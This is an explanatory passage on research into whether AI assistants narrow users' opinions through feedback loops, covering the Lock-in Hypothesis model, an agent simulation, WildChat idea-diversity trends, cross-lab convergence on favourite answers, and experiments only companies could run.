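All of these studies measure what assistants write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a feedback loop in which an assistant changes what its users think and then learns from them.

In one mathematical model, a group of people estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect measurements and consult an AI that combines everyone's estimates. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own view, so people count the same evidence again and again.

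If the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of λ₂, then with n people each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

n × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product of the three numbers is 0.64, so the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually correct the group. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the right answer. The threshold at 1 is similar to the one in Hardt's retraining model.

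This makes lock-in look easy for an assistant with millions of users, because n is so large, but the weights may shrink as the group grows. The researchers point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views.

The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 agents, all run by the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Each agent held an opinion, scored from 0 to 1, on a topic from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model summarised all the opinions, and the agents consulted it as an expert before updating their views. On all four topics the agents converged, usually near one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions were split at the start, with an average near 0.5, and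 ended up around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

This may reflect the model's own opinions as much as the feedback. The same model played every agent and the expert, so the group could have moved towards whatever view the model already favoured each time. To tell these apart, researchers could run one topic many times from the same starting opinions. The group would end at 0.1 in some runs and 0.9 in others if feedback amplified early luck, but always at the same end if the model's built-in opinion decided the result.

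Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations on a website that gave access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be in the tree. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

| Comparison | Diversity of users' ideas |
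|---|---|
| Messages to GPT-4 over the year | Fell |
| Messages to GPT-3.5 over the year | Rose |
| Trend after each of three version updates | Turned downward all three times |
| The same heavy users after updates | Fell, but not quite significantly (p = 0.07) |

The downward turns after updates are the most interesting result, because most outside influences change gradually and wouldn't cause a sudden bend on the day of an update. Two of the updates gave fairly consistent results across other measures of diversity, and one did not.

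A change in who was using the site could also explain the bends. A new version might attract programmers or lead people to move certain tasks from one model to the other. GPT-4 data was also missing for four months of the year. Comparing heavy users with themselves reduces the effect of changes in who used the site. In that comparison, diversity fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The same people may also use a new version differently. Someone who finds that it writes better essays on religion may ask for more of them without having changed any beliefs.

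These results also don't establish a feedback loop. That would require OpenAI to have trained its updates on users' earlier messages, and only OpenAI knows how far it did. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early and recommend randomised experiments. They also measured what people type to an assistant, which may differ from what people go on to make with its help. A 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer examines the latter.

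### Labs that learn from one another

The argument from shared favourites depends on labs being separate urns, but labs that train on one another's text and compete for the same leaderboard voters may behave more like one large urn.

Patel and colleagues' results fit this idea, since linked urns should grow more alike over time. The models' use of "serendipity" fits too, since it is a rare word that one model may have picked up from another's text. But models can copy a word without popularity feedback. If an early model happened to use "serendipity" often and others learned it from that model's answers, they would all use it even if nobody's choices had made it more popular. A shared urn would also require the word to spread further as more models used it, but in OLMo, later training made it rarer.

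Copying also can't easily explain the agreement already present in older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the census, gives the shared favourite about 60% of the time, compared with about 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-3.5 Turbo can't have learned its answers from later rivals, though they could have learned theirs from it, because developers have used ChatGPT's answers as training data. A cleaner test would use a model pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If that model ranked oak, hammer and carrot first, the favourites came from human writing; otherwise, copying between models would become a much stronger explanation.

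Leaderboards would mostly add steady selection for what their voters like. But assistants agree most on choices like whether to name an oak or a maple, which voters have little reason to care about. Shared voters could more plausibly explain similarities in tone, layout and length, which the census doesn't measure.

The links don't seem strong enough to make every lab conform. DeepSeek's V3.2 scores 3.23 bits in the census, compared with 1.61 for an earlier version built on the same pretrained model. The two versions' answers differ much less at the lowest temperature, so most of the change is in how widely the model samples. Claude's fifth generation also moved away from the common answers while its rivals' text was still spreading online. Each company can evidently undo some of the sameness through its own training choices.

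Chinese and American labs probably have fairly different users, which makes them a rough natural comparison. In the census, models from Chinese labs average 1.59 bits and those from the leading American labs 1.54, so they are about equally conventional. If each lab's users had determined its models' most common answers, we would expect a larger gap. Common text and copying both predict the similarity. However, all the prompts were in English, and answers in Chinese might differ more.

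### What only the companies can test

The other two tests are whether an arbitrary early lead lasts and whether stronger feedback increases the effect. Neither test can be done on deployed assistants with these observational studies, because nobody outside the companies can give an answer a head start or change the weight on ratings.

Finished answers can't show how the sameness arose either. An assistant that writes lighthouse stories 70% of the time may have started at that rate, or users' preferences or chance results in one month may have moved it there.

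Feedback logs and saved model versions would help distinguish these explanations. For each release, a company would need to know how often the previous version wrote each kind of story, how often users saw and liked it, and how often the next version wrote it. If lighthouse stories already made up 70% of the total before the company used any ratings, feedback didn't create that share. If the share rose because users liked a larger fraction of the lighthouse stories they saw than of other stories, the cause was steady selection.

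Logs alone might still be misleading, because popular answers are often also better ones, so an experiment would be more convincing. A company could train two copies of one model on the same ratings, except that one copy's data would include twice as many showings of clockmaker stories, with the same rate of likes per showing. If that copy then wrote more clockmaker stories than the other, training would be rewarding exposure as well as approval. The company could collect new ratings of each copy's answers over several rounds to see whether the difference lasted, and repeat the experiment with a heavier weight on ratings to see whether the difference grew.
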